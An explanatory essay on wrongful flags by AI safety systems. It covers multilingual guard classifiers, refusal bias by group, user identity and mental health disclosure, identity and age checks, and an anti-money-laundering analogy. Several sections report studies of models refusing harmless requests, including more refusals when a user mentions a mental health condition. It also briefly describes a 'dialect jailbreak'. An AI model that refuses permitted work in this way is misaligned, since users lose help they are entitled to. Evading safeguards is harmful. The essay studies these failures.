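Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard were equally bad at sorting Arabic messages, each with a 59% chance of ranking a hateful message above a harmless one. Qwen3Guard flagged little and missed most of the hate, while PolyGuard flagged far more messages of both kinds. If a provider that feared lawsuits over missed threats in Arabic lowered its threshold without improving the filter, its results for Arabic speakers would mostly shift from Qwen3Guard's pattern to PolyGuard's, with more hate caught but also more harmless messages flagged.

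Larger models don't necessarily narrow the gap between languages. In nine of the languages, the average chance of ranking a pair correctly rose from 65% for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 81% for each of the larger models. In Arabic and Hindi it hardly changed, so the gap grew.

These figures are not error rates for ordinary conversation, where few messages look so much like hate speech. Developers built the guard models to check requests to a chatbot rather than for this task. Sabadin and Harding work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety-detection systems, so they may benefit if buyers lose confidence in existing ones.

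Small differences between languages may also be due to chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a filter had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 messages per language would still show a gap of about 9 points between the best and worst. Polish speakers therefore can't conclude much from the difference between 31% and 26%. But the filters missed far too much hate in Arabic and Hindi for chance to explain it.

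Government researchers found a smaller difference in protection. In the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, institutes from eight countries and the European Union tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. Human reviewers judged whether each reply was relevant and avoided enabling harm. The models usually did slightly worse outside English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English results.

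The models were weakest against attempts to trick them out of their safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable reply only about half the time. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

This exercise measured the models' own replies, without the separate classifiers that a commercial provider may add. An acceptability rate also isn't a false positive rate, because a model can avoid harm by refusing questions it should answer. The results are therefore better evidence about protection from harm than about who gets wrongly blocked.

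Weaker protection in a language doesn't have to come with more wrongful refusals. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models refused fewer harmful requests in less-resourced languages but still answered harmless ones. It also found that the models often still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally, even when they failed to refuse. A provider might therefore be able to improve protection in these languages by using that internal signal instead of lowering the threshold for refusal for everyone.

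*TukaBench* (2026), a set of tests in African languages, found that models often refused around half of the harmless prompts overall. They also gave more incoherent or off-topic replies in African languages than in English. Such replies leave a harmless question unanswered, as a refusal does, but a count of refusals would miss them because no safety filter records a block.

Refusals are harder to count outside English. The government researchers noticed that models avoided direct rejections in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where these would seem impolite. Many researchers identify refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and a translated search could miss polite refusals. Using another AI model to classify the replies doesn't fully solve the problem, since in this exercise its classifications differed from those of human reviewers on 19% of the Japanese replies.

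### When the question is about a particular group

A model can also refuse because of the people a request mentions, regardless of who is asking. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used four collections of English prompts and had other AI models classify more than 7 million replies.

Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts overall in a collection of statements about minorities, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused a message that included the words "I love my people and I am proud to be Jewish", with the explanation that it couldn't provide anything that people might see as discriminatory.

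The rate at which models refused harmless prompts varied more by model than by group. On the same collection, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 3.3% of harmless prompts, while an Indian model called Airavata refused half. Models that refused more harmless prompts did not reliably block more harmful ones. On a different collection, Airavata refused 41% of harmless prompts but still complied with 12% of harmful ones. Both figures were below 1% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

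Across all the models, the correlation between the two kinds of error was close to zero. This means that some developers have much better filters than others, so a high rate of wrongful refusals is not a sign of safety. It doesn't mean that a provider can raise a given filter's threshold without making one kind of error more common. Harmful replies were also measured unreliably, because the two AI judges often disagreed about which replies were harmful, and such noise tends to hide a correlation. The judges agreed closely about refusals, so the figures on harmless prompts are more reliable.

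Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models protect people with disabilities less well than racial and religious groups, but their figures give this little support beyond one weak model, Airavata. It complied with 9% of the hateful prompts about mental disability, a higher rate than for any other group. For most of the other models, the rate for mental disability was well below 1% and often no higher than for other groups. DeepSeek-R1-7B's rate was lower for mental disability than for any other group.

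Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, looked only at harmful requests. They wrote 800 templates, such as a request for an essay arguing that some group deserves no education, and filled in the names of 41 groups. They tested the prompts on two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and on Llama 3.1 70B. The models refused most often when the target was Mexicans, transgender people, Jews or Muslims, and less often when it was Americans, Canadians, French people, men or Taoists.

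None of those refusals was a false positive, since the models should have refused every request. But the two studies' findings are consistent. If the word "Jewish" makes a model rate the surrounding text as riskier, the model will refuse more attacks on Jewish people and also more harmless remarks by and about them. Jewish people would then be better protected from abuse but get worse service when they ask about their own lives.

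People who argue against abuse face a similar problem. Sabadin and colleagues found that the small version of Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of the messages that quoted or referred to hate speech to oppose it. It also flagged 52% of the English messages in which people used a slur for their own group in a friendly way. A filter may therefore flag a charity that asks an AI model to help it answer racist messages.

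### When the model knows who is asking

Researchers usually test whether models treat users differently by putting a short biography before an otherwise identical question. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) used this method with 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model at the time, declined to answer almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase.

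Some of Claude's refusals look like suspicion. With less educated users from Iran or Russia, it avoided topics including nuclear power, weapons and drugs. But it also avoided anatomy and women's health, and it told one imaginary user that a question seemed too technical for someone from a "small village". That is more condescension than misuse screening, though the user still gets no answer.

AI-written biographies can also be caricatures, and real users rarely introduce themselves by describing their schooling. Anthropic has replaced this model several times since, so the figures are evidence that a leading commercial model can behave this way, but they don't establish that current models do.

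In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared how two open-weight models respond when users state their identity and when they only write in a dialect. The researchers asked the models to complete more than 2,000 sentences about politics, religion, race and gender. Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white, while Qwen3-VL refused nobody.

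The refusal rate was much lower when the user gave no biography and wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak". For African American Vernacular English, however, removing the biography seems to explain most of the drop. In their counts, Gemma gave a non-committal reply instead of completing the task 630 times with the Black biography, 116 times with the dialect and no biography, and 95 times with standard English and no biography. Singlish did produce fewer such replies than standard English, at 16.

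It is also unclear how many of these replies had anything to do with safety. Of the 1,743 that the researchers counted as refusals, only 38 were outright blocks, and the white biography produced more of those than any other version. In the rest, the model avoided the task in some other way, such as asking for the full prompt. Having to ask twice is still worse service, but these replies are weak evidence that Gemma treated Black users as likely to misuse it.

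A user's stated identity can affect refusals in ways that developers did not intend. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that ChatGPT refused requests for restricted information 5% more often when the user claimed to support the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, than when the user claimed to support the Philadelphia Eagles. For left-leaning political requests, the difference was 10%. Some of the differences between teams matched their fans' politics, so the model may have been inferring users' political views. A provider that checks only for racial or religious bias would miss this kind of difference.

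There is also evidence that such effects are shrinking. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 open-weight models to adopt one of 15 identities, such as a Muslim or a physically disabled person, and then classify a text. Because the identity was assigned to the model and not the user, the test is only indirect evidence of how models treat different users. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time, while the newer and smaller Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time. Gemma was the exception, with its second generation refusing more than its first.

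Across the two sensitive tasks, the models refused more often on average for a Black identity (15%) than for an able-bodied one (4%). But the task and the model mattered more, and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues think earlier researchers overestimated the effect of identity. They may be right about simple questions, but the largest recent effect comes from models acting as agents, which carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser.

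### Mental health and disability

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested several commercial models on 176 harmless tasks and 176 harmful counterparts. Each task came in three versions: one had no biography, one described a project coordinator who liked films and travel, and one added the sentence "I have a mental health condition." The table shows how often three of Anthropic's models refused the harmless tasks.

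| Model | No biography | Plain biography | Biography with a mental health condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

More than half of the increase for Opus came from the plain biography, which mentioned nothing sensitive, so any irrelevant personal detail may have made the request look odd. Adding the condition raised the rate by another 8 points, or about 14 tasks. Yildirim warns that the extra effect of the condition was usually modest and not always statistically significant. He also tried a physical disability or a chronic illness instead on a few of the models, and did not consistently find the same pattern.

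When given a biography that mentioned a mental health condition, Opus refused about 32 more harmless tasks than with no biography, but only about 2 more harmful ones, because it already refused nearly all of those. Other models gained more protection. GPT-5.2, for example, refused 59% of the harmful tasks instead of 49%. But misuse is rare in real use, so even a modest increase in wrongful refusals affects many more people than the extra caution protects.

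These experiments tested the models' own refusals, so they don't show whether a provider's classifiers or human reviewers treat people with mental illnesses differently. But they suggest a risk for products that remember past conversations. If someone told a chatbot about her depression in March, it might be more likely to refuse to help with her work in June, and she would have no way of knowing why. Users could protect themselves by hiding their conditions, but then the chatbot couldn't take those conditions into account when they wanted it to.

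The content of a refusal can also harm people seeking mental health support, even if it is only an unwanted hotline number. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) draws on the experiences of people who turned to chatbots for this support and of professionals who provide it. Many of the users found the generic advice in refusals dismissive or impossible to follow, and people with disabilities could find wellness tips insensitive. Professionals generally wanted chatbots to send people to human help, but recognised that this might make a person in distress feel abandoned.

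A mistaken police report could hurt them far more. Media reports discussed in *Beyond the Single Turn* describe people who came to harm when their families asked for mental health assistance and the police responded. The threshold for reporting someone in a mental health crisis should therefore be higher than usual. A reviewer who treats mental illness as a sign of danger would report such people on weaker evidence.

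## Who fails identity and age checks?

Anyone without an accepted document fails an identity check, and so do many people who have one. In a US government test of five commercial products, the best rejected about one genuine user in ten and the worst rejected more than half. At least one product made more mistakes about Black people. Age checks are most likely to wrongly reject adults who are just over the age limit. The effect on AI users depends largely on whether a provider requires a check from everyone or offers it to people it would otherwise block.

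### What happens during a check

A remote identity check usually begins with the user photographing a passport or driving licence. Software then decides whether the picture is readable and the document genuine. People without these documents can't complete this step. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British firm that ran a national trial of age checks for Australia, reports in *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) that First Nations people, new migrants and young people are statistically less likely to hold official ID. An expired licence can also fail, as can a genuine document of the wrong kind. Anthropic, for example, rejects temporary paper IDs, which may be all an asylum seeker has.

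Some services then compare the user's name, date of birth and address with outside records, such as those of a licensing office or a credit agency. A recent immigrant, or a young adult who has never borrowed money, may have no credit record to match. Someone who has changed her name or gender marker may have contradictory records, even though each was right when an official made it. The large tests of identity checks focus on documents and faces, so they don't show how often honest people fail at this step.

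The next step is a selfie, which software compares with the photo on the document. Patrick Grother, who tests these systems at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the process in *Face Recognition* (2026). The software turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar the two lists are. If the similarity score is above a threshold, it treats the photos as showing the same person.

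When the software compares one selfie with one document, it can reject the document's rightful owner (a *false non-match*) or accept an impostor (a *false match*). Only a false non-match shuts out a legitimate user. Requiring a higher similarity score reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches. A provider that worries more about impostors than about lost customers will therefore turn away more legitimate users.

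A liveness test checks that a live person is in front of the camera, not a photograph, mask or video. Some tests require the user to follow an instruction, such as to turn their head, which is hard for someone who can't move their neck or see the instruction.

Age estimation is a separate kind of check. A model estimates the user's age from their face, and sometimes from their voice or hand movements, without identifying them.

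### One in ten at best

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for the US government, paid for a test of the whole process. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 3,991 people across the United States and its territories. Between August 2023 and April 2024, participants tried five products in random order, using their own phones to photograph their ID and take a selfie for each. The researchers reviewed each attempt by hand to remove likely fraud, and gave the products animal names to keep the vendors anonymous.

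| Product | Genuine users rejected | Margin for calling a group's rate different |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ± 4.5 points |
| Badger | 14.3% | ± 7.9 points |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ± 4.9 points |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ± 5.5 points |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ± 8.2 points |

Dingo rejected more than 21% of Black participants and more than 21% of those with the darkest skin, both outside its margin for equitable results. Wombat rejected unusually few Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. The other three products showed no significant differences by race, skin tone, age or sex, but the margins are wide. Marmot could have rejected 6% of one group and 15% of another and still counted as equitable. The group with the darkest skin had only 576 people, and Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog all had rejection rates close to the upper limit for that group. A larger study might well have found a gap in those products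 too.

The true failure rate could be higher or lower than these figures. Fatima and colleagues left out people who gave up partway, who were probably less comfortable with the technology, and everyone in the study had an ID to photograph. But participants never learned whether they had passed, so they had no reason to try again in better light, as a real user might. The study also doesn't report how many impostors each product accepted, so Marmot may have turned away fewer honest people partly because it was less strict.

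It is also unclear which step caused most of the rejections. GSA planned to study this and whether people with newer or more expensive phones fail less often. If they do, some of the burden falls on people because they are poor.

GSA once said it would keep facial recognition out of Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service, because of equity concerns. By the time its test results on digital ID verification appeared, it was adding face matching, according to Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024). A government can offer to check people's documents in person, but an AI company has no local office where a rejected user can show a passport.

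### Which faces the software gets wrong

Face matching has improved a great deal. Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them strongly. A company that still uses old software will therefore reject people whom current software would accept.

False non-matches now depend heavily on picture quality, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. The rate rises when a dark face gets too little light or a fair one gets too much. A badly adjusted camera photographs very tall or very short people at an angle, which also causes errors. A second attempt near a window might fix some of these problems, if the service allows another try and explains what went wrong.

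False match rates vary between groups even when the photos are excellent, partly because developers train the software on too few faces from some groups. In results Grother presents for one algorithm, photos of different men born in Poland falsely matched about once in 24,000 comparisons, while photos of different men born in Ghana falsely matched about once in 1,550. All the men were aged 20 to 35, and the threshold was the same for everyone.

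In an ordinary check, that difference mainly helps impostors. But when a provider uses faces to stop banned users from opening new accounts, a false match shuts out an innocent person. Suppose the provider compares each new selfie with a list of 1,000 banned men of the same age and origin as the applicant. If the comparisons were independent, an innocent Polish man would have about a 4% chance of matching someone on the list, and an innocent Ghanaian man about a 48% chance. A sensible provider would require a much higher similarity score for such searches, but Ghanaian men would probably still face more false matches unless it also used a fairer algorithm.

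### Disability

Grother describes a "capture envelope", the range of conditions in which face recognition works reliably. In his example, the head can tilt sideways by no more than 8 degrees and turn or nod by no more than 5. Blur, closed eyes, unusual expressions and anything covering the face also cause errors.

Many disabled people will struggle to stay within those limits. A tremor can blur the picture, and a blind person may not know whether her face is in the frame. Facial palsy can affect a person's expression or keep one eye from opening or closing. Grother lists injury among the main causes of the remaining errors, along with long-term ageing, childhood and very poor images. Someone whose face has changed since her licence photo was taken may therefore also fail the check.

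How often this happens is largely unknown. NIST divides its results by age, sex and region of birth, and Fatima and colleagues divided theirs by age, sex, race and skin tone, but neither has a category for disability. Adding one to the GSA study would not have been enough, because only about four of its participants would have had a condition that affects one person in a thousand. Face Equality International, an alliance of organisations for people with facial differences, has campaigned for technology that works for them. Such campaigns can show that a problem exists, but measuring it would require a study that deliberately recruited people with particular conditions.

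### Why young adults have to prove their age

Age estimation helps people who have no documents, but a face doesn't show whether someone turned 18 last week. Services therefore add a buffer. Under a "Challenge 25" rule, a service lets through anyone the software estimates to be 25 or older and asks everyone else for more proof. A 20-year-old has to prove her age even if the software estimates it correctly.

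Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, tested age estimation for NIST on millions of official photographs. The table shows results from their August 2025 update for an algorithm from Regula, one of the more accurate developers, when the legal limit is 18.

| Challenge age | Minors who pass as adults | Adults who need more proof | Adults who would need more proof with perfect software |
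|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% | 18.5% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 25.5% | 24.1% |

The last column follows from NIST's equal weighting of the 54 ages from 18 to 71. Seven of those ages are below 25, so even perfect software would challenge 7 out of 54 adults, or 13%. Almost all of the burden therefore comes from the buffer, not from the software's mistakes. Better software would help mainly by making a smaller buffer safe. The burden would be heavier on a service whose users are mostly young.

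Raising the challenge age from 25 to 31 doubles the number of adults who need more proof, but stops only about two more minors in every thousand. A provider that is liable for the minors it lets in but not for the adults it delays has a reason to choose 31 anyway. Providers use the same kind of safety margin when they screen requests, but with age checks we can see how many more adults it delays.

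A provider can't judge an algorithm by the adults' figures alone. At a challenge age of 25, software from Viante asked only 3.6% of adults for more proof, but it let through 12.8% of minors. (NIST calls a minor who passes a "false positive", which is the opposite of a wrongful flag.)

Retrying an age check helps some people more than others. In a one-minute video of Grother, the estimates of his age changed as he talked, smiled and frowned, so a second selfie can produce a different estimate. But some errors persist for years. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000, and the algorithms consistently overestimated his age, often by about five years. An adult whose age the software consistently underestimates will probably fail again.

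The newest algorithms make smaller errors, with smaller gaps between groups, according to Biometric Update's article on NIST's May 2026 results, *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. One algorithm, from Onfido, had a false negative rate of 6.0% for females and 12.8% for males. NIST uses "false negative" for an adult who has to provide more proof, so with this algorithm men had to do so about twice as often as women.

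### Australia's trial

Australia's trial tested younger age limits, mostly on school students, and wrongful rejections were again most common among people just over the limit. With a limit of 13, the systems wrongly rejected 24% of 13-year-olds, 10% of 14-year-olds and 6% of 15-year-olds. With a limit of 16, they rejected 14% of 16-year-olds and 9% of 17-year-olds according to the results table, but 8.5% and 2.6% according to the accompanying text. Even the higher figures understate the errors, because the testers left out two providers that did consistently badly at that limit, and teenagers can't avoid those providers if an app they want to use relies on one.

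The trial's conclusions on fairness are harder to accept. The average error was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.01 years for those with the darkest, which is 18% more. The testers compared each group with the overall average, which put the darkest-skinned group only 11% above it. They applied the four-fifths rule, an American guideline on discrimination at work, and concluded that the gap was acceptable. But average error doesn't measure how often people are rejected. A small difference in the average can matter a lot to people near the age limit, and the Age Check Certification Scheme acknowledges that it might be worth examining pass and fail rates by skin tone.

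Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* also reports as a headline finding that the systems performed "broadly consistently" across groups, including Indigenous people, but according to Part D, the samples were too small for such comparisons. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that a Guardian analysis of the trial's data found the software less accurate for people with Indigenous or south-east Asian backgrounds. Electronic Frontiers Australia (EFA), a digital rights group, objects more generally to the upbeat tone. EFA's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released* argues that the technology still has "significant gaps and margins of error". The group had been criticising the trial since its preliminary report in June 2025, but the trial's own tables support this claim.

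### When ChatGPT takes an adult for a teenager

When OpenAI introduced age prediction in January 2026, it said that ChatGPT would consider how long an account had existed, when the user was usually active, how they used it and what age they had given. An adult misclassified as a teenager gets a version that restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual or violent role play. To lift the restrictions, the adult can take a selfie through Persona, an outside company that also checks IDs. Persona took part in the Australian trial, where its average error ranged from 0.86 to 3.31 years across groups.

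An approach like this spares most adults from any check. Some lawmakers want to check everyone instead. The GUARD Act, which Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would make chatbot companies verify every user's age, and a typed birth date would not be enough. The table compares three designs for a million adults. The figures are based on two assumptions: that behaviour-based prediction misjudges 2% of adults (an invented figure), and that 10.5% of the people who need an identity check fail it, as with Marmot.

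| Design | Adults who need an identity check | Adults who fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict age from behaviour, then check those who seem under 18 | 20,000 | about 2,100 |
| Estimate everyone's age from a selfie, then check those who seem under 25 | 126,000 | about 13,000 |
| Check everyone's identity | 1,000,000 | about 105,000 |

How many people must take the hardest check matters far more than small differences in its accuracy. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part F* reports that a second method can reduce errors when the first gives an uncertain result.

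However, the table probably makes the first two designs look better than they are, because it rests on the assumption that the errors are unrelated. A 19-year-old who uses ChatGPT for coursework may behave like a teenager and look like one, and she is also less likely than an older adult to have an ID, so the same person can fail at every stage. Even people who pass have to give an outside company a picture of their face or passport to regain the access they had before. Some people will refuse, especially if they use the chatbot to discuss their health or politics.

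### Who gets trusted access?

Trusted access programs use identity checks to give people more access to AI models. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 for defensive security workers. Individuals could verify their identity, companies could apply for a whole team, and researchers who needed the most permissive models could ask for an invitation. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, which could help professionals its filters now block.

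These schemes have to establish what a person does as well as who she is, and a passport proves only her identity. Someone on a large bank's security team can point to her employer, but a student who looks for software flaws in her spare time may do equally useful work and have nobody to vouch for her. OpenAI's route for individuals is valuable for this reason, though requiring an invitation for the most permissive models could still favour people with a reputation.

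The problem is likely to be worse in biology. A university can confirm that a scientist works in a supervised laboratory, and a drug company can promise to cover the cost of misuse. A researcher between jobs or at a small college abroad may be able to offer neither. A provider that relies on institutions to vouch for people will tend to admit those who already have the most resources. Applicants also need an account, so a virologist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude can't apply, however qualified she is. Governments can narrow access further, as the June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Fable did.

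Many legitimate users would never think of applying. The recruiter who says OpenAI banned him after he pasted in security testers' CVs isn't a security professional, and neither is a novelist writing about a hacker. A nurse with one question about a poison won't fill in a form to get the answer.

### Does verification reduce wrongful flags?

Verification reduces wrongful refusals when the alternative is to block everybody. If a filter blocks 1,000 virologists and the provider adds a check with Marmot's failure rate, the 895 who pass get their answers and the other 105 are no worse off than before. If the provider had previously answered all 1,000, the same check would create 105 wrongful refusals.

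A check can also change what a provider is willing to answer. In the earlier example, a provider that paid for all the harm blocked any request with more than a 1 in 400,000 chance of misuse. Suppose the chance for a type of biology question is 1 in 50,000, and everyone who asks must take a check that stops 90% of attackers and 10.5% of honest users. Among those who pass, the chance of misuse falls to about 1 in 450,000, so even this cautious provider will answer them.

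The best argument for trusted access is that it protects honest users without increasing the provider's risk. But this depends on the identity check stopping most attackers, which is far from certain. The check can catch forged passports, but it can't detect intent, so an attacker with a real passport can pass. Having to give a name might still deter them.

By the same calculation, the chance of misuse among people the check rejects rises to about 1 in 5,800, more than eight times what it was before. Nearly all of them are still innocent, but a provider that uses the failed check as a warning sign now has a reason to treat all their other requests more strictly. The provider also has less to lose by blocking people who never apply, since its most valuable biology customers have already moved to the verified group, so it might tighten the filter for everyone outside that group, including the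 nurse.

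## What happened when banks were made liable for their customers' crimes?

Banks that faced large fines for missing their customers' crimes sent the authorities far more reports, and some stopped serving whole groups of customers. There is fairly good evidence that pressure from regulators increases reporting. The evidence that it leads banks to drop customers is weaker, because banks also drop unprofitable customers, and it is hard to tell whether they did so for that reason or because of the cost of complying with the law.

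### Four duties and a one-sided penalty

Laws against money laundering (hiding where criminal money came from) and terrorist financing give a bank four main duties. It must identify its customers, monitor their transactions, report suspicious activity, and check names against sanctions lists of people and organisations it may not do business with.

American banks must report every cash transaction over $10,000. Criminals split large deposits into smaller ones to avoid this, so since 1996 banks have also had to file a *suspicious activity report* on anything they find suspicious. As the economist Takáts explained in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the authorities deliberately keep the word "suspicious" vague so that launderers can't learn exactly what to avoid and banks have to keep improving their methods. As a result, a bank can't be sure it has reported enough.

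Missing a customer's crime can be very expensive for a bank. AmSouth Bank paid $50 million in 2004 for failing to file reports, and in October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges and paid about $3 billion. Liability for sanctions breaches is strict in the United States, so even a careful bank can be penalized for processing a prohibited payment.

Regulators don't fine a bank for reporting an innocent customer, and American law protects it from lawsuits over the report. The law also forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report. If the bank then closes the account, it has a reason to say as little as possible, since an explanation might reveal the report. A bank once mistakenly reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, for money laundering. Newspapers covered the mistake because he was famous, but most people who are wrongly reported would never find out.

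### How a large fine can make reports useless

Takáts modeled this imbalance. A bank pays to monitor a transaction and gets a signal, suspicious or not, which is sometimes wrong. It then decides whether to file a report, which takes staff time. A short form can't convey everything the bank knows, so the authorities see only whether the bank reported the transaction. They then decide how hard to investigate. If they prove that an unreported transaction was laundering, they fine the bank.

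Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 transactions are laundering and that the signal is right 90% of the time. The bank sees 1,080 suspicious transactions, 90 of them laundering, and 8,920 that look innocent, 10 of them laundering. Monitoring costs $10 per transaction and a report costs $100. The authorities have a 1% chance of uncovering any laundering that the bank didn't report.

If the bank doesn't monitor transactions, it is fined once on average. Monitoring all of them and reporting the suspicious ones costs $208,000 and reduces the expected number of fines to 0.1, which is worthwhile if the fine exceeds about $231,000. Reporting the innocent-looking ones as well costs another $892,000 and reduces the expected number to zero, which is worthwhile if the fine exceeds about $8.9 million.

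| Fine for a miss | What the bank does | Reports | Laundering cases proved, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Doesn't monitor | 0 | 9 |
| $231,000 to $8.9 million | Reports suspicious transactions | 1,080 | 67 |
| Above $8.9 million | Reports everything | 10,000 | 9 |

The last column depends on how the authorities divide their effort. In the model, the best level of effort is proportional to the chance that a transaction is laundering. In the middle row, laundering is about 74 times as common among reported transactions as among the rest. If a 1% chance of discovery is right for unreported transactions, 74% is right for reported ones. When the bank reports everything, the authorities can't tell which transactions looked suspicious, so they can justify only about a 9% chance of discovery for each. The bank has spent over a million dollars, and the authorities do no better than if it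 had reported nothing.

Takáts suggests lower fines or a fee for each report. A fee of $100 would raise the upper limit in the example from $8.9 million to $17.8 million, because the bank would then pay for each false positive. The authorities could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, so the fee would discourage useless reports without making banking more expensive overall.

He also finds that the fine should be lower when laundering does more harm, because the authorities investigate more serious crimes harder. They catch more of what the bank misses, so a smaller fine gives the bank the same incentive.

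Cheap reporting makes the problem worse. In the example, if a report cost the bank less than about $1.26, no fine would work, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor would also make it report everything. Takáts expected technology to lower reporting costs, and software that drafts reports automatically could do that.

### Did banks really cry wolf?

American data from the years around 2000 fit the model. Fines and restitution for money laundering offences rose about sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of suspicious activity reports filed by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000, and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects the reports, worried in 2005 that banks had decided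 to file "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

This suggests but does not prove that the extra reports caused the decline. After the September 2001 attacks, investigators may have shifted their attention from ordinary laundering to terrorism, which would also have reduced prosecutions. The fines Takáts counts for the later years were also small compared with the one TD Bank paid in 2024.

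The number of suspicious activity reports filed by all institutions has kept growing, from fewer than 700,000 in 2004 to about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, partly because other businesses also had to start filing them. For *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, so they reported about 4% of what their systems flagged. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of the reports.

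The second figure can understate the precision of the reports. An investigator may find a useful report in the database years later without contacting the bank, and some reports about real criminals lead nowhere because nobody has time to pursue them. The lobby group also has an interest in showing that the rules waste its members' money. But even if the true share of useful reports were several times higher, most reports would still concern people nobody investigated.

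The best evidence on cause comes from Italy. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses confidential records from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-money-laundering authority. It compares changes in reporting at banks that inspectors visited with changes over the same period at banks they didn't visit. This helps rule out causes that affect all banks equally, such as a national rise in crime. Inspected banks filed more reports afterwards, especially if the authorities followed up with an intervention.

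However, the increase included better reports too, whereas a pure "crying wolf" effect would have added only low-quality ones. Pressure from the authorities seems to have led Italian banks to find more activity worth reporting, as in the middle row of the table. Both findings could be right, because an inspection is much milder than a $3 billion fine, and it may be that moderate pressure improves reporting while extreme pressure ruins it.

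Lawmakers have tried to fix the problem by changing the duty as well as the fine. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) reports that the United States and Europe moved from fixed rules towards a "risk-based" approach because of excessive and useless reporting. A bank now concentrates on the customers and transactions it considers most dangerous. It has more freedom to ignore trivial cases, but it must defend its judgement to a supervisor afterwards.

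### Who lost their accounts

A bank can also reduce its risk by having fewer risky customers. Dropping a whole class of customers instead of judging each one is known as de-risking, and regulators object to it. It became a major issue in the United States soon after the September 2001 attacks. According to Thomson Reuters, the first customers that banks considered too risky or too expensive to check were embassies, charities and money services businesses such as remittance firms.

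The US Treasury published its first strategy on de-risking in April 2023, after consulting more than three dozen banks, non-profits, regulators and others. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* (2023), the Treasury thought de-risking had most affected small and medium-sized money services businesses, non-profits working in dangerous foreign countries, and foreign banks that sent few payments through American banks.

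The people who lose may never have dealt with the bank that made the decision. If a bank drops a remittance firm, a cleaner in Minneapolis may have no cheap way to send money to her mother in Somalia. If it drops a foreign bank, that bank's customers can lose access to dollar payments. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, about half of national banking authorities and about three-quarters of the large international banks reported a decline in these relationships between banks.

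Charities more often face delays than closures. The Charity & Security Network, which campaigns on this issue, reported on a survey of 305 American non-profits that work abroad in *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017). Two-thirds had had trouble with financial services. Slow transfers were the most common problem, affecting 37%, while about 6% had had an account closed. Counting only closures would therefore miss most of the harm, since a transfer that arrives a month late can leave a clinic without medicine.

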